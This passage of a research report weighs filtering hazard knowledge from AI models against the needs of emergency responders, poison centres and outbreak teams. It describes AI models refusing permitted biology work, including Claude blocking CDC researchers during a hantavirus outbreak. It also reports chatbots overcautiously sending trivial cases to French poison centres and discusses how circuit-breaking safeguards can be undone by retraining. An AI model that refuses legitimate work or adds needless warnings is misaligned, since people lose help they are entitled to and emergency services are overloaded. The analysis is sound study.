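A nurse tank, which farmers tow to a field, holds about 3,800 litres. If one leaks badly at night in a light wind, the crew has to protect people for 1.4 kilometres downwind. In a moderate wind the distance drops to 300 metres, because stronger wind disperses the gas faster. Crews seldom carry a wind gauge, so the Guidebook includes visual signs, with rustling leaves indicating a light wind and blowing dust and loose paper a moderate one. If the tank is burning, under Guide 125 the crew should isolate the area for 1,600 metres in every direction.

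A practised reader could probably do all this in a couple of minutes. CAMEO Chemicals' *UN/NA 1005* shows the same figures on a single page, and CAMEO Chemicals can map them around the address of the spill. The distances in both tools are for transport accidents, so a crew called to a leak at a fertiliser depot or a refrigerated warehouse can't rely on them in the same way.

### When there is no placard to read

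Without a number, the crew follows the Guidebook's flowchart, looking first for the name of the material, then for a placard or label, and then at the outline of the railcar or trailer. If none of these is available, the crew uses Guide 111, for mixed loads and unidentified cargo. This guide again specifies 100 metres of isolation and breathing apparatus, with isolation extended to 800 metres if a tank is on fire. It also lists nearly every possible hazard, including explosion, a violent reaction with water, and suffocation without warning.

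Guide 111 is sound guidance for the first ten minutes, but it doesn't help the crew identify the substance. Its next step is to phone a national emergency centre. The Guidebook lacks the physical and chemical properties that WISER's identification tool gave crews to compare with what they could see.

At about 5 a.m. on 2 January 2017, someone in Amarillo, Texas, called for help from a house where people were short of breath and losing consciousness. According to *Phosphine Exposure Among Emergency Responders* (Hall, Patel and colleagues, 2018), responders first suspected carbon monoxide, but their monitors detected none. They then discovered that someone had applied a restricted pesticide outside the house several days earlier and that people had tried to wash it away the day before. The pesticide had released phosphine, a highly toxic gas, on contact with the water.

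Of the 51 responders at the scene, 40 wore no respiratory protection. Fifteen of those 40 later received medical care, some only as a precaution, and seven reported new or worsening symptoms within a day. None of the 11 who wore protection reported symptoms. When investigators asked why, 14 of the unprotected responders gave reasons. Five hadn't known they needed protection or hadn't been told to use it, four hadn't known the gas was there, and four thought rescuing people mattered more.

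WISER and Guide 111 were both available in 2017, and following Guide 111 would have put every responder near the house in breathing apparatus. But 38 of the 51 responders set out thinking they were going to a medical emergency, so, as in Goiânia, they had no reason at first to consult a reference.

### Small crews and small health departments

Most of the tools do well on the first two of the five tests, content and access. Together they contain most of what a crew needs, and the Guidebook and CAMEO Chemicals are free for anyone to use. They can also be fast enough. NLM listed all six as apps or downloads, so a crew out of mobile range can use them if someone installed them beforehand, and a printed Guidebook doesn't need a battery.

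A dispatcher with a good connection can also do the searching. *Situation awareness of emergency response centre personnel during chemical incidents*, an interview study in Sweden, describes operators who look up a substance in a database while the rescue service is on its way. The operators acknowledged that they might know little about chemicals, and they depended on callers to describe the smoke, the smell or any orange signs on a lorry.

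Interpretation, the fourth test, is harder to pass. US rules require first responders to have training in the Guidebook, but in Amarillo, 29 of the 40 responders who went unprotected had taken at least one emergency response course. Hall and colleagues conclude that standard courses alone may not ensure that people use the right equipment.

Amarillo's responders worked for a city and had a hazmat team to call on. Most American firefighters are volunteers who train around other jobs, and a rural department may go years between serious chemical leaks. Its members are likely to be less practised with the green tables than Amarillo's crews were, and to wait longer for specialists. In many places, a police officer or an ambulance arrives before any fire engine. Hall and colleagues cite national surveillance data on 1,275 emergency workers who were hurt or fell ill at chemical releases between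 2002 and 2012. About 46% of the firefighters among them had worn respiratory protection, compared with 2.3% of the ambulance staff and 1.4% of the police. The data leave out everyone who stayed well, so they don't measure how often each group uses protection in general.

Local health departments face a similar shortage of specialists. Amarillo, a city of about 200,000 people, asked the state health department for toxicological advice on the day of the incident. A rural county with a handful of health department staff would have to do the same, or call a poison centre. CHEMM has guidance on caring for patients, but someone in the department has to know that it exists. Love and colleagues describe how NLM relied on librarians around the country to teach local responders about its tools. When an agency closes or moves a program, that teaching has to start again.

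The loss of WISER also affected responders outside the United States. *Responding to A Hazardous Materials Incident in Nepal* recommends WISER and the Guidebook to responders with little access to hazmat training.

### Who keeps the tools up to date

The ammonia figures show why the fifth test matters. The *Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* in the Guidebook's 2000 edition gives a single set of distances for all large ammonia spills: 60 metres in all directions, then 500 metres downwind by day and 1.1 kilometres by night. That edition was current in January 2002, when a freight train derailed at Minot, North Dakota. The National Academies list the accident among the few toxic gas releases in transport that have killed people in recent decades. For one rail tank car on a calm night, the 2024 edition gives 300 metres in all directions and 4.1 kilometres downwind. A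 crew using the old edition would protect people over about a quarter of the downwind distance now advised, and nothing on the page would show that the figure was out of date. Any copy of WISER still running on a phone will become more outdated in the same way.

Keeping such figures current takes scientific work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* documents how researchers derived the distances for the 2024 edition. New editions of the Guidebook have come out every four years. Because three governments share the work, it depends less on any one agency's plans than WISER did. CHEMM and REMM also began at NLM, but they outlasted WISER because another part of the US health department took them over.

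No clear evidence shows that the cuts at US health agencies in 2025 and 2026 have damaged any of the six tools. The NIOSH Pocket Guide may be at risk, because NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety, is part of the CDC. Michigan State University researchers surveyed 624 current and former CDC workers between February and April 2026, and 94% said their unit had become too weak to achieve its mission, according to CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts*. People who were angry about the cuts may have been more likely to respond, and 191 of the respondents had already left the agency. The results cover the whole CDC, so they don't show whether anyone has stopped checking the Pocket Guide. The survey didn't cover the transport department, which produces the Guidebook, or the national weather and oceans agency, which produces CAMEO Chemicals.

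### What a general model would add

For a tank with a readable number, a general AI model adds very little and could do harm. Web archives still hold the 2000 table, so a model's training data may include several different distances for ammonia. Without looking up the distance, the model might give 1.1 kilometres when the current answer is 4.1. In this case, filtering hazard knowledge out of the model deprives the crew of almost nothing, and it would help them if they would otherwise have trusted the model over the book.

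A model is more useful in situations the printed tools don't cover. The Guidebook's flowchart does not apply when more than one dangerous material is involved, and crews are instructed to phone for help. CAMEO Chemicals can predict how two substances might react, but only if the crew can name them. *Finding toxicological information* reports that the databases it reviews mostly cover pure chemicals and much less often commercial products. A firefighter in a garden shed full of leaking bottles may know only the brand names and the smell. An unfiltered model could take a plain-language description of these, work out the likely ingredients and suggest which gas they might be giving off. It could also consider the patient's symptoms together with the scene, which otherwise requires moving between CHEMM and CAMEO Chemicals.

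In Amarillo, a dispatcher could have told a model that several people in a house were collapsing, that monitors showed no carbon monoxide, and that someone had just washed away a pesticide. An unfiltered model would probably have named phosphine. A model whose developers had removed text on toxic gases might have suggested some other pesticide poisoning, or carbon monoxide despite the readings. The pesticide's label or a poison centre could also have identified the gas, but more slowly.

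Whether filtering would remove this ability depends on the filter. A biology-only filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would leave nearly all of it in place. A narrow chemical filter aimed at weapons production should also spare the plentiful text on spills, pesticides and household accidents. A broader one could catch the Guidebook itself, because seven of its nearly 400 pages cover the criminal or terrorist use of chemical, biological and radiological agents. If the filter dropped whole documents because of a single portion, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter did, it could remove the entire book because of those seven pages. Copies of individual guide pages elsewhere on the web might make up for some of that loss.

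Rural crews are more exposed to this than city crews. Without a mobile signal, they can't reach a commercial model and could only run an open-weight model on a laptop in the truck. Developers have the strongest reason to filter hazard knowledge out of open-weight models.

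## French poison centres in 2026: specialist advice by telephone and its limits

When a handbook doesn't answer a question about a poisoning, the next step is usually to telephone a poison centre. Its staff advise the public and health professionals at any hour, usually free of charge. Callers don't have to name the poison or know which book to consult, which makes a poison centre one of the strongest substitutes for a model that lacks hazard knowledge. But centres have limited staff to answer calls, and in 2026 French centres struggled to cope when chatbots and AI search answers began sending them people who had eaten out-of-date yoghurt.

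### What happens on a call

In Arizona, specially trained pharmacists answer calls with support from physicians, according to the Arizona Poison and Drug Information Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In Paris, nurses and doctors answer them. The procedure is much the same everywhere.

Suppose a father rings because his two-year-old has been drinking from a bottle of paracetamol syrup. The specialist asks what the child swallowed, how much and when, what the child weighs, and how the child looks now. If the child is struggling to breathe or won't wake, the father should ring for an ambulance first. Otherwise the specialist estimates the largest dose the child could have had. If 50 millilitres are missing from a syrup with 24 milligrams in each millilitre, that is 1,200 milligrams, or 100 milligrams per kilogram for a 12-kilogram child. The specialist compares this with the dose at which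 paracetamol endangers the liver, then tells the father either to watch the child at home or to take the child to hospital for a blood test.

An emergency doctor may ring about an unconscious patient when nobody knows what the patient took. The specialist works from the toxidrome, the pattern of signs and symptoms that suggests a class of poison, so the doctor can start an antidote such as atropine before laboratory results arrive. A senior toxicologist is on call for the hardest cases.

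For a branded product, the specialist looks up the ingredients in a database shared by France's eight centres. It includes detailed compositions that manufacturers treat as trade secrets, according to the *Rapport d'activité Toxicovigilance 2025* (2026) from Anses, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety. Those compositions aren't on the web, so even an unfiltered model would not have learned them. A firefighter who knows only brand names may therefore get a better answer from a poison centre than from any general model.

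Poison centre staff often ring back later to see how the patient is doing. The Oklahoma centre took 36,167 calls in 2025 and made 34,335 follow-up calls, according to OU Health Sciences' *RAND Study Shows U.S. Poison Centers Save Nation Billions Each Year*. Staff also record each case, which lets them notice patterns that no single doctor would see. French centres repeatedly alerted Anses to banned insecticides on sale at markets and online, including dichlorvos, which blocks the same enzyme as sarin. The consumer protection authority then investigated the street sellers and asked websites to withdraw their offers.

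Some centres can send drugs as well as advice. Belgium's centre keeps an emergency stock of antidotes that hospitals seldom hold, and made 25 deliveries from it in 2025, according to the Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026). It doesn't stock drugs that a patient needs immediately, such as hydroxocobalamin for cyanide poisoning, because they would arrive too late.

A specialist can also help callers who couldn't have used a database, by asking them questions. Bruce Ruck, who manages the New Jersey centre, says in Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* that the most important detail often comes out in conversation rather than in what someone types into a search bar. A chatbot can ask questions too, but it has to be able to recognise alarming answers.

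### Who rings, and how often

American poison centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the association of the country's 53 centres. About 2.09 million involved a person's contact with a possible poison, and 286,000 were requests for information. Of all cases, 24% came from hospitals and other health facilities.

The Paris centre, which also covers French Guiana and the French Antilles, helps with about 40,000 poisonings a year, according to an AFP dispatch published as Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026). That is about 110 a day, close to the American average of 125 per centre. Belgium's single national centre had 64,775 contacts in 2025, or 177 a day. Two-thirds of its calls about possible poisonings came from the public and 16% from health professionals. Children under five made up about 30% of the people and animals involved,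 and paracetamol led to more calls than any other product.

(Many countries have no poison centre at all.)

### Evidence that centres keep people out of hospital

The American research institute RAND (2026) estimated the value of US poison centres. HealthDay reports that David Metz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, surveyed 46 of the 53 centres and carried out 12 interviews. They put the benefit at $16.77 for every dollar spent (range about $13 to $29), and the total at about $3.1 billion a year. About half of that, $1.52 billion, comes from avoiding medical care that people didn't need, according to the Maryland Poison Center's *New RAND Study Shows U.S. Poison Centers Save the Nation Billions*. Shorter hospital stays account for $725 million and a lower risk of death for $574 million. These last two items relate to better treatment rather than fewer visits.

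RAND's figures come from a model, not from a trial comparing patients with and without a centre. They depend heavily on what callers would otherwise have done, since advising a parent who would have stayed at home anyway prevents no hospital visit. America's Poison Centers, which has an interest in the result, released the study. But even if RAND had counted twice as much avoided care as there really was, the return would still be above $12 for each dollar. According to the Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Economic Impact*, a separate study of callers in Minnesota found a return of $12 to $18, mainly because staff helped people with low-risk exposures to stay at home.

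Much of a centre's value comes from telling worried people that they are fine. A call about something harmless saves money if the caller would otherwise have driven to an emergency department, but not if the caller was worried only because an AI system had warned them.

### The surge in France from July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Google introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, in France. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris poison centre, told AFP that a sudden rise in calls had swamped his staff since then. In at least half of the calls, people mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some ask about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had a slug in it. They apologise for ringing about something that seemed trivial to them, and explain that the AI's answer had frightened them and included the centre's number.

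AFP gave July and August figures for four other cities. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) added daily numbers for Toulouse at the end of November.

| Centre | Rise in July and August | Other figures reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | 51% | |
| Lyon | 33% | |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, against about 100 normally |
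| Marseille | 78% | Recently up 140% |
| Paris | | Up by more than 100% at times since 23 July |

The evidence that AI caused the rise in calls is circumstantial but fairly good. The timing fits. When calls double, half of them are extra, and about half of Paris callers mention AI, though some of those people would have rung anyway. Part of the early increase may also be seasonal if the centres compared it with the spring, because summer brings more stings and accidents with pool chemicals. But the season would not easily explain a rise that was still growing in Marseille in November.

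Online information can also reduce calls to poison centres. In the United States, contacts with the centres have fallen since the 2010s, probably because people found answers on the web, while the average case has become more severe, according to *The public health win hiding in plain sight*. People there seem to have looked up easy questions on ordinary web pages instead of calling, whereas in France AI answers have apparently led people to call with such questions again. Belgium's Centre Antipoisons had already noticed calls prompted by AI in 2025. It found some of the referrals very appropriate and others pointless, but its calls rose by only 1.33% that year.

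### Why a busy line is worse than the percentages suggest

The Marseille poison centre has one phone line for all callers. Katharina von Fabeck, who heads the centre, told AFP that emergency and intensive-care doctors use it when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. Between 6:30 and 10 p.m. the centre gets 40 calls an hour. One person answering alone would have 90 seconds for each call, and two people would have three minutes, including the time to write up the case. Later at night only one person is on duty.

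Waiting times grow faster than the number of calls. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one person answering and calls arriving at random,

average wait = average call length × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the time that the person is already on the telephone. Suppose calls last five minutes on average. At six calls an hour the person is busy half the time, and a new caller waits five minutes. At nine calls an hour, a rise of 50%, the wait is 15 minutes. At 12 an hour the queue never clears. A real centre can put more staff on in the evening and hurry the trivial calls along, but a rise like the one in Bordeaux can still do far more than add half to the wait.

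The centres can't quickly hire the staff they need. On 14 October their association asked the health ministry for €2 million a year, and the ministry told AFP that solutions were under study. Split evenly, that is €250,000 for each centre. Staffing one extra seat round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time people on France's 35-hour week, before allowing for holidays. The money might therefore pay for about one more person answering calls at any given time at each centre. The work is also driving staff away. Two doctors in Paris have already given up, despite help from pharmacy and medical students, and some of the Marseille staff are thinking of leaving.

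Poison centres in other countries also have little spare capacity. Funding for American centres fell by 8% in real terms between 2011 and 2024, according to the Illinois Poison Center (2026). The Swiss centre, Tox Info Suisse, has vacant posts, and the number of calls it receives is growing faster than the population.

The French centres have considered a recorded message asking people without symptoms to ring back in office hours. It would deter minor enquiries, such as those about yoghurt or slugs, but it could also deter someone who has taken too much paracetamol. That person may feel well for most of the first day, although the antidote works best within about eight hours. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, notes that the centres don't want to discourage calls for fear of missing a dangerous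 poisoning. A second line for hospitals would at least keep a doctor with a comatose patient from waiting behind minor enquiries, but it would need staff.

The centres could also answer more common questions on their websites. Belgium's poison centre has changed its site, but it is too early to tell whether that helps. French doctors have written to Google, Mistral and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but none of the companies had replied by 26 November.

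### Overcautious answers and filtered models

The French surge is a case of bad or overcautious answers, and isn't evidence of harm from hazard filtering. Nobody has shown that a filter left the models behind those answers without the knowledge they needed, and a filter aimed at weapons is unlikely to remove advice on slugs and yoghurt. Korvaul blames developers who, to avoid legal liability, have their models send users to an emergency line at the slightest doubt. That is plausible, but the companies haven't confirmed it.

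Sending someone to a poison centre is often right. Rutgers describes a pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform for advice. It told her to ring the centre, where specialists considered the drug and the stage of her pregnancy. The French callers got the same advice about things that needed no specialist. A model needs some knowledge of toxicology to distinguish these cases, and in particular enough to tell a user that something is safe.

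Filtering a model's training data could add to poison centres' workload if it removed enough information about poisons. A filtered model that declines questions about poisons would sensibly suggest a poison centre instead. If the filter has removed most of what the model would have known about pesticides, the model can't tell a dangerous exposure from a trivial one and has to refer both. A narrow filter that kept information about household poisonings would avoid most of these extra calls.

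Filtering hazard knowledge out of AI models also makes some doctors more dependent on the poison centre's telephone line. An emergency doctor whose filtered model can't identify a class of poison needs someone at the centre to answer in time. If the line is blocked, that doctor has nothing better than the filtered model, while a colleague with an unfiltered model can still use its answer. Unnecessary calls therefore do more harm when defenders rely on the centre for information their models lack.

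## The hantavirus outbreak of 2026: public health staff refused by an AI model

Doctors and local officials turn to public health agencies when they face an unfamiliar infection, and staff at those agencies now use AI models too. During a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude refused requests from researchers at the CDC. The refusals came from Claude's restrictions rather than from hazard filtering, and nothing suggests that the model lacked the knowledge. This is still the closest observed case to a defender relying on a filtered model in an emergency.

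### The outbreak on the Hondius

Hantaviruses can cause severe breathing problems and death, and people usually catch them from rodents. The strain on the Dutch cruise ship Hondius, called Andes virus, can also pass between people in close contact, as the news site NOTUS explained in May. Early that month there were seven confirmed cases, two suspected infections and three deaths, according to Straight Arrow News' *How a changing CDC is handling the hantavirus outbreak*. By then, one passenger had died in South Africa after disembarking, and a woman in Spain who had shared a flight with that passenger had tested positive.

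The CDC was slow to respond. Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) reports that public health experts noticed how quiet the agency was, and the World Health Organization (WHO) took the lead. The CDC then increased its outbreak staff from three to 100, according to Newswav's *CDC boosts staff working on containing hantavirus outbreak from 3 to 100*. By 24 June it had finished monitoring Americans who might have caught the virus. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported that none of the American passengers fell ill.

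A month later, on 27 July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, mentioned that Claude's restrictions had blocked CDC researchers "working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak". The article doesn't say what the researchers asked, which version of Claude they used, how long the block lasted, what they used instead or how Anthropic responded.

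It is therefore impossible to say whether the block slowed the response. The good outcome for American passengers is weak evidence that the block did no harm, because the WHO and other countries did much of the work to contain the virus.

### What Claude was refusing in May and June

A small public test from the same weeks suggests what the researchers may have encountered. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell, a user of the forum Hacker News, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Instead of an answer, pell got a notice that the model's safety filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and an offer to continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model. General questions about the virus weren't blocked. One thread can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that the block depended on the kind of help requested,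 not on the word "hantavirus".

Complaints grew in June, when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. Users found that it wouldn't answer high-school-level biology questions, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's summary of The Verge's reporting. Fable 5 passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own statements largely support the complaints. The company told The Verge that its "overly conservative" safeguards blocked "most queries tied to biology work". In August it wrote that it had expected the safeguards to block many harmless requests by mistake, and had known that this would frustrate legitimate biology users. It accepted this because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. The blocking came from classifiers that check both the user's request and the model's output.

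However, Fable 5 is unlikely to have caused the refusals at the CDC. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and the US government restricted it on 12 June because of an unrelated cybersecurity weakness. It became available again on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, but the CDC had finished its monitoring by then. Fable 5 was therefore available for only about three days of the monitoring. An earlier Claude model, with milder safeguards, is the more likely source of the refusals.

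### How often models refuse harmless biology questions

The best measurements of such refusals come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which are either plainly benign or close to the boundary. Close-to-boundary prompts ask for general or widely known information about a risky subject, such as virology, laboratory safety or the history of bioweapons. Ten of the 24 themes among the 144 prompts are close to the boundary.

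The researchers put every prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, with no follow-up questions. If the developer's system blocked the exchange, the researchers counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, but generic or related information did not. All three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies.

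Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the 144 prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models. SecureBio has since begun testing models regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a newer Claude model did far worse than any in the original study. The last column below converts the percentages into an average number of prompts.

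| Model | When tested | Harmless prompts answered | Refused, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 52 models | April to July 2026 | Over 98% | Fewer than 3 |
| o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 nano, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 | April to July 2026 | 95.3% to 97.8% | 3 to 7 |
| Several Claude models, including Opus 4.8 | April to July 2026 | 86.3% to 89.4% | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | 78.7% | 31 |
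| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April to July 2026 | 76.3% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October 2026 | 37.3% | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | 56.7% | 62 |

A health worker who picked a model at random would therefore seldom be refused, but one who relied on Claude would be refused often. The Claude models that refused the most harmless prompts were also among the best at refusing hazardous ones. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made most of their mistakes on prompts near the boundary between harmless and hazardous, and Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict there but don't restrict biology in general. This is less reassuring for an outbreak team than for a biology teacher, because much of the team's work lies near that boundary. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as requests for practical instructions.

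The benchmark doesn't measure how often Claude refuses requests from the CDC, because its prompts were chosen to probe the boundary rather than sampled from the work of health departments. Each prompt was a single question, so the results don't show whether a researcher could get past a refusal by explaining the purpose. A question refused in the benchmark may still be answered in practice, since Fable 5 passed blocked questions to Opus 4.8, which answered at least 86% of the harmless prompts.

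The scores also have a weakness that matters for models trained on filtered data. The graders checked whether a reply had the requested substance, not whether it was accurate, so a confident but false reply could count as an answer. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on filtered data, and they were among the models that answered about 98% or more. Their score shows that they rarely refuse harmless biology questions, but they may still lack the knowledge to answer them correctly.

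### Switching to another model

When an AI model refuses a researcher's question, the most obvious substitute is another model, and the BioTIER results suggest that this should usually work for harmless questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then leading models from OpenAI and Google, each answered about 98% or more of them.

CDC staff probably had alternatives to Claude. Two months before the outbreak, their parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had cut off all its employees' access to Claude because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military use of the model. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, HHS emailed staff to tell them to move their work to other approved tools and that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following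 US injunction* that federal workers began to regain access in early April, after a judge issued an injunction. If HHS still approved ChatGPT and Gemini in May, a CDC researcher could have pasted a blocked question into one of them within about a minute.

The March cut-off also shows how switching models can disrupt work. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, another HHS agency, told NOTUS that "there is no substitute" for Claude in "serious scientific work" such as reviewing studies, drafting regulatory documents and writing code. Reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts for it, and the employee doubted that Gemini could analyse complex study reports as well. This is one anonymous person's opinion about slow, demanding work. Someone who needs a single fact about hantavirus loses much less by changing models than someone halfway through a long analysis.

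An organisation may also have to approve the second model before using it. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and industry rules before moving work elsewhere. A health department that handles patients' records faces similar checks. If it completes them before an outbreak, it can switch in minutes rather than risk getting the second model too late to help. Having two approved models also guards against interruptions unrelated to biology. Claude users had two of these in the first half of 2026.

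Switching to another developer's model is less dependable if the researchers' questions went beyond harmless biology. Laboratory scientists at the CDC may need detailed methods for working with viruses, which BioTIER classes as material for verified scientists only. Other developers' models also refuse some of that material, and how much they refuse can change within weeks.

The CDC could also consult its own experts. David Fitter, who managed its response, called hantavirus "a known pathogen" and credited those experts with an effective response, according to the CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of a briefing on 13 May. Published references covered some of the practical questions, and a state laboratory could use them without an AI model. For instance, a guide by the American Society for Microbiology explains which antibody results confirm a case in a patient with matching symptoms, and warns that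 one type of antibody can stay detectable for months after infection.

Help from specialists abroad was less certain. Over the previous 16 months, the administration had at times restricted CDC scientists from talking to their foreign counterparts, according to Fortune (2026). The CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of its 24 June briefing mentions work with colleagues in Argentina, where health workers have long experience of Andes virus, so the restrictions evidently didn't prevent all contact.

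### How a refusal differs from a gap in training

A user may get no help from a model either because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge, and these two problems have very different remedies.

A developer can loosen a model's refusals centrally and quickly. Between 29 October and 5 November, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to 82, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes the change to the blocks that Anthropic's system applies around the model, so Anthropic did not need to train a new one. A developer can also exempt particular users, such as a CDC team, on the day they ask. Anthropic was already supplying trusted organisations with Claude Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the safeguards.

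When a developer filters hazard text out of a model's training data, the model lacks that knowledge, and the developer cannot unlock it for any user, whatever their credentials. To restore it, the developer would have to train the model on the missing text and test it again, which is unlikely to happen while an outbreak team waits.

Filtering a model's training data can, in one respect, hinder defenders less than a classifier does. A classifier that blocks questions about hantavirus vaccines may also block a scientific paper on the subject that a researcher pastes into the conversation. A filtered model with no such classifier could read the paper and reason from it, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did with the passages they were given.

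Fable 5's classifiers blocked most biology work, whereas a narrow filter might remove only some laboratory methods and leave a model able to discuss hantavirus symptoms, testing and spread. The share of questions that Claude refuses is therefore a poor predictor of what a filtered model would fail to answer.

Switching to another model worked in 2026 because developers had made different choices. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a common boundary, with free access to everything on the harmless side, and recommend removing only the most dangerous tier of material from training data. If all developers filtered more broadly than that, a researcher could find the same knowledge missing from every model.

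## Retrieval from vetted hazard sources paired with a filtered model

When a researcher pastes a scientific paper into a conversation, the model can use knowledge that its training left out. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model before it answers. If experts have checked the collection for accuracy, and it contains what the developer filtered out of the training data, a filtered model might answer a toxicologist's question about as well as an unfiltered one and cite a page that the toxicologist can check.

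### From a question to a cited answer

LiverTox, a reference from the US National Institutes of Health, describes how more than 1,300 medicines can damage the liver. It reads like an encyclopedia, so a doctor with a patient waiting may struggle to find the few relevant lines. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step retrieval system built on LiverTox.

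1. Splitting. The researchers cut 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 passages of about 1,500 characters each, keeping paragraphs whole. Each passage carries a label with the drug's name and the section it came from.
2. Indexing. BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical literature, turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Matching. BioBERT turns the doctor's question into an embedding too, and a search program looks for the passages closest to it. If the question names a drug, the program searches only that drug's entry. It also gives some sections more weight than others.
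4. Answering. The language model receives the question with the five best passages, and writes an answer that cites the sections it used.

The usual measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖).

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, meaning they have nothing in common. A search for a question about yellow skin can therefore return a passage on jaundice that doesn't contain the word "yellow".

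Matching by meaning works less well for codes. The numbers 1005 and 1050 may have very similar embeddings, so a system built on the Emergency Response Guidebook would also need exact search for UN numbers. Splitting documents into passages can also damage tables. If a passage from the Guidebook's ammonia table lost its column headings, the model would receive a distance without the wind speed it applies to.

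Long manuals raise a different problem, because the answer may depend on a whole chapter. *SafeMate* (2025) describes a design for an assistant that draws on emergency guidance from the CDC and the US disaster agency FEMA. The assistant groups related passages, summarises each group and then summarises the summaries, so a search can match either one paragraph or a summary of many.

### The open-book test

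O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazard text that was not in the training data. They took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question from each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract included.

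The filtered models scored close to chance when tested closed-book, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when tested open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap arises because the best answers combine what a model reads with what it already knows. They may have contributed to the gap by asking Claude for questions that also required "solid background knowledge".

The result is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only the last of the four steps. The researchers always gave the model the right abstract, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it, and they liken the test to perfect retrieval. They also told Claude to write about the science of creating biothreats and to avoid biodefence, so the test contains few, if any, questions about diagnosis or treatment. There is no obvious reason, though, why a filtered model would handle such text less well.

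### How circuit breaking blocks the substitute

O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, a safeguard that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results. The researchers attached small sets of extra parameters to six layers. They trained these parameters to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text but, on hazardous text, to turn them at right angles to the originals (a cosine similarity of zero) so that later layers receive no usable information.

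Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer, because filtering had left them unable to recall the material and circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract. The combination failed only when the researchers retrained the models on biothreat papers and also gave them the abstracts, and it then failed in every model.

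Under a proposal in the same paper, a company that runs its model on its own servers could keep databases of hazard knowledge and let the model search them only when serving a trusted user. (Deciding whom to trust is a problem in itself.) The company could open a database to an outbreak team in minutes, without retraining the model, and close it afterwards. Circuit breaking would defeat this plan because the model would be unable to work with the passages it retrieved. The company would have to run a second copy of the model without circuit breaking for its trusted users.

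Rathi and Radford suggest giving those users a fully capable model instead, while the public gets the filtered one. They found that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model with fairly little compute, without starting from scratch. A company could prepare such a version before any emergency. It would restore more capability than a database does, because the model could use hazard knowledge without looking it up, but a leak of that model would be more serious.

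Developers of open-weight models can't control which sources people connect to them. A hospital can connect a downloaded model to LiverTox or its own protocols without permission, and attackers can connect their own collections. If the model has circuit breaking, the hospital might accidentally undo it, since retraining on ordinary text is enough to do so.

### Retrieval in toxicology, and hazmat models without it

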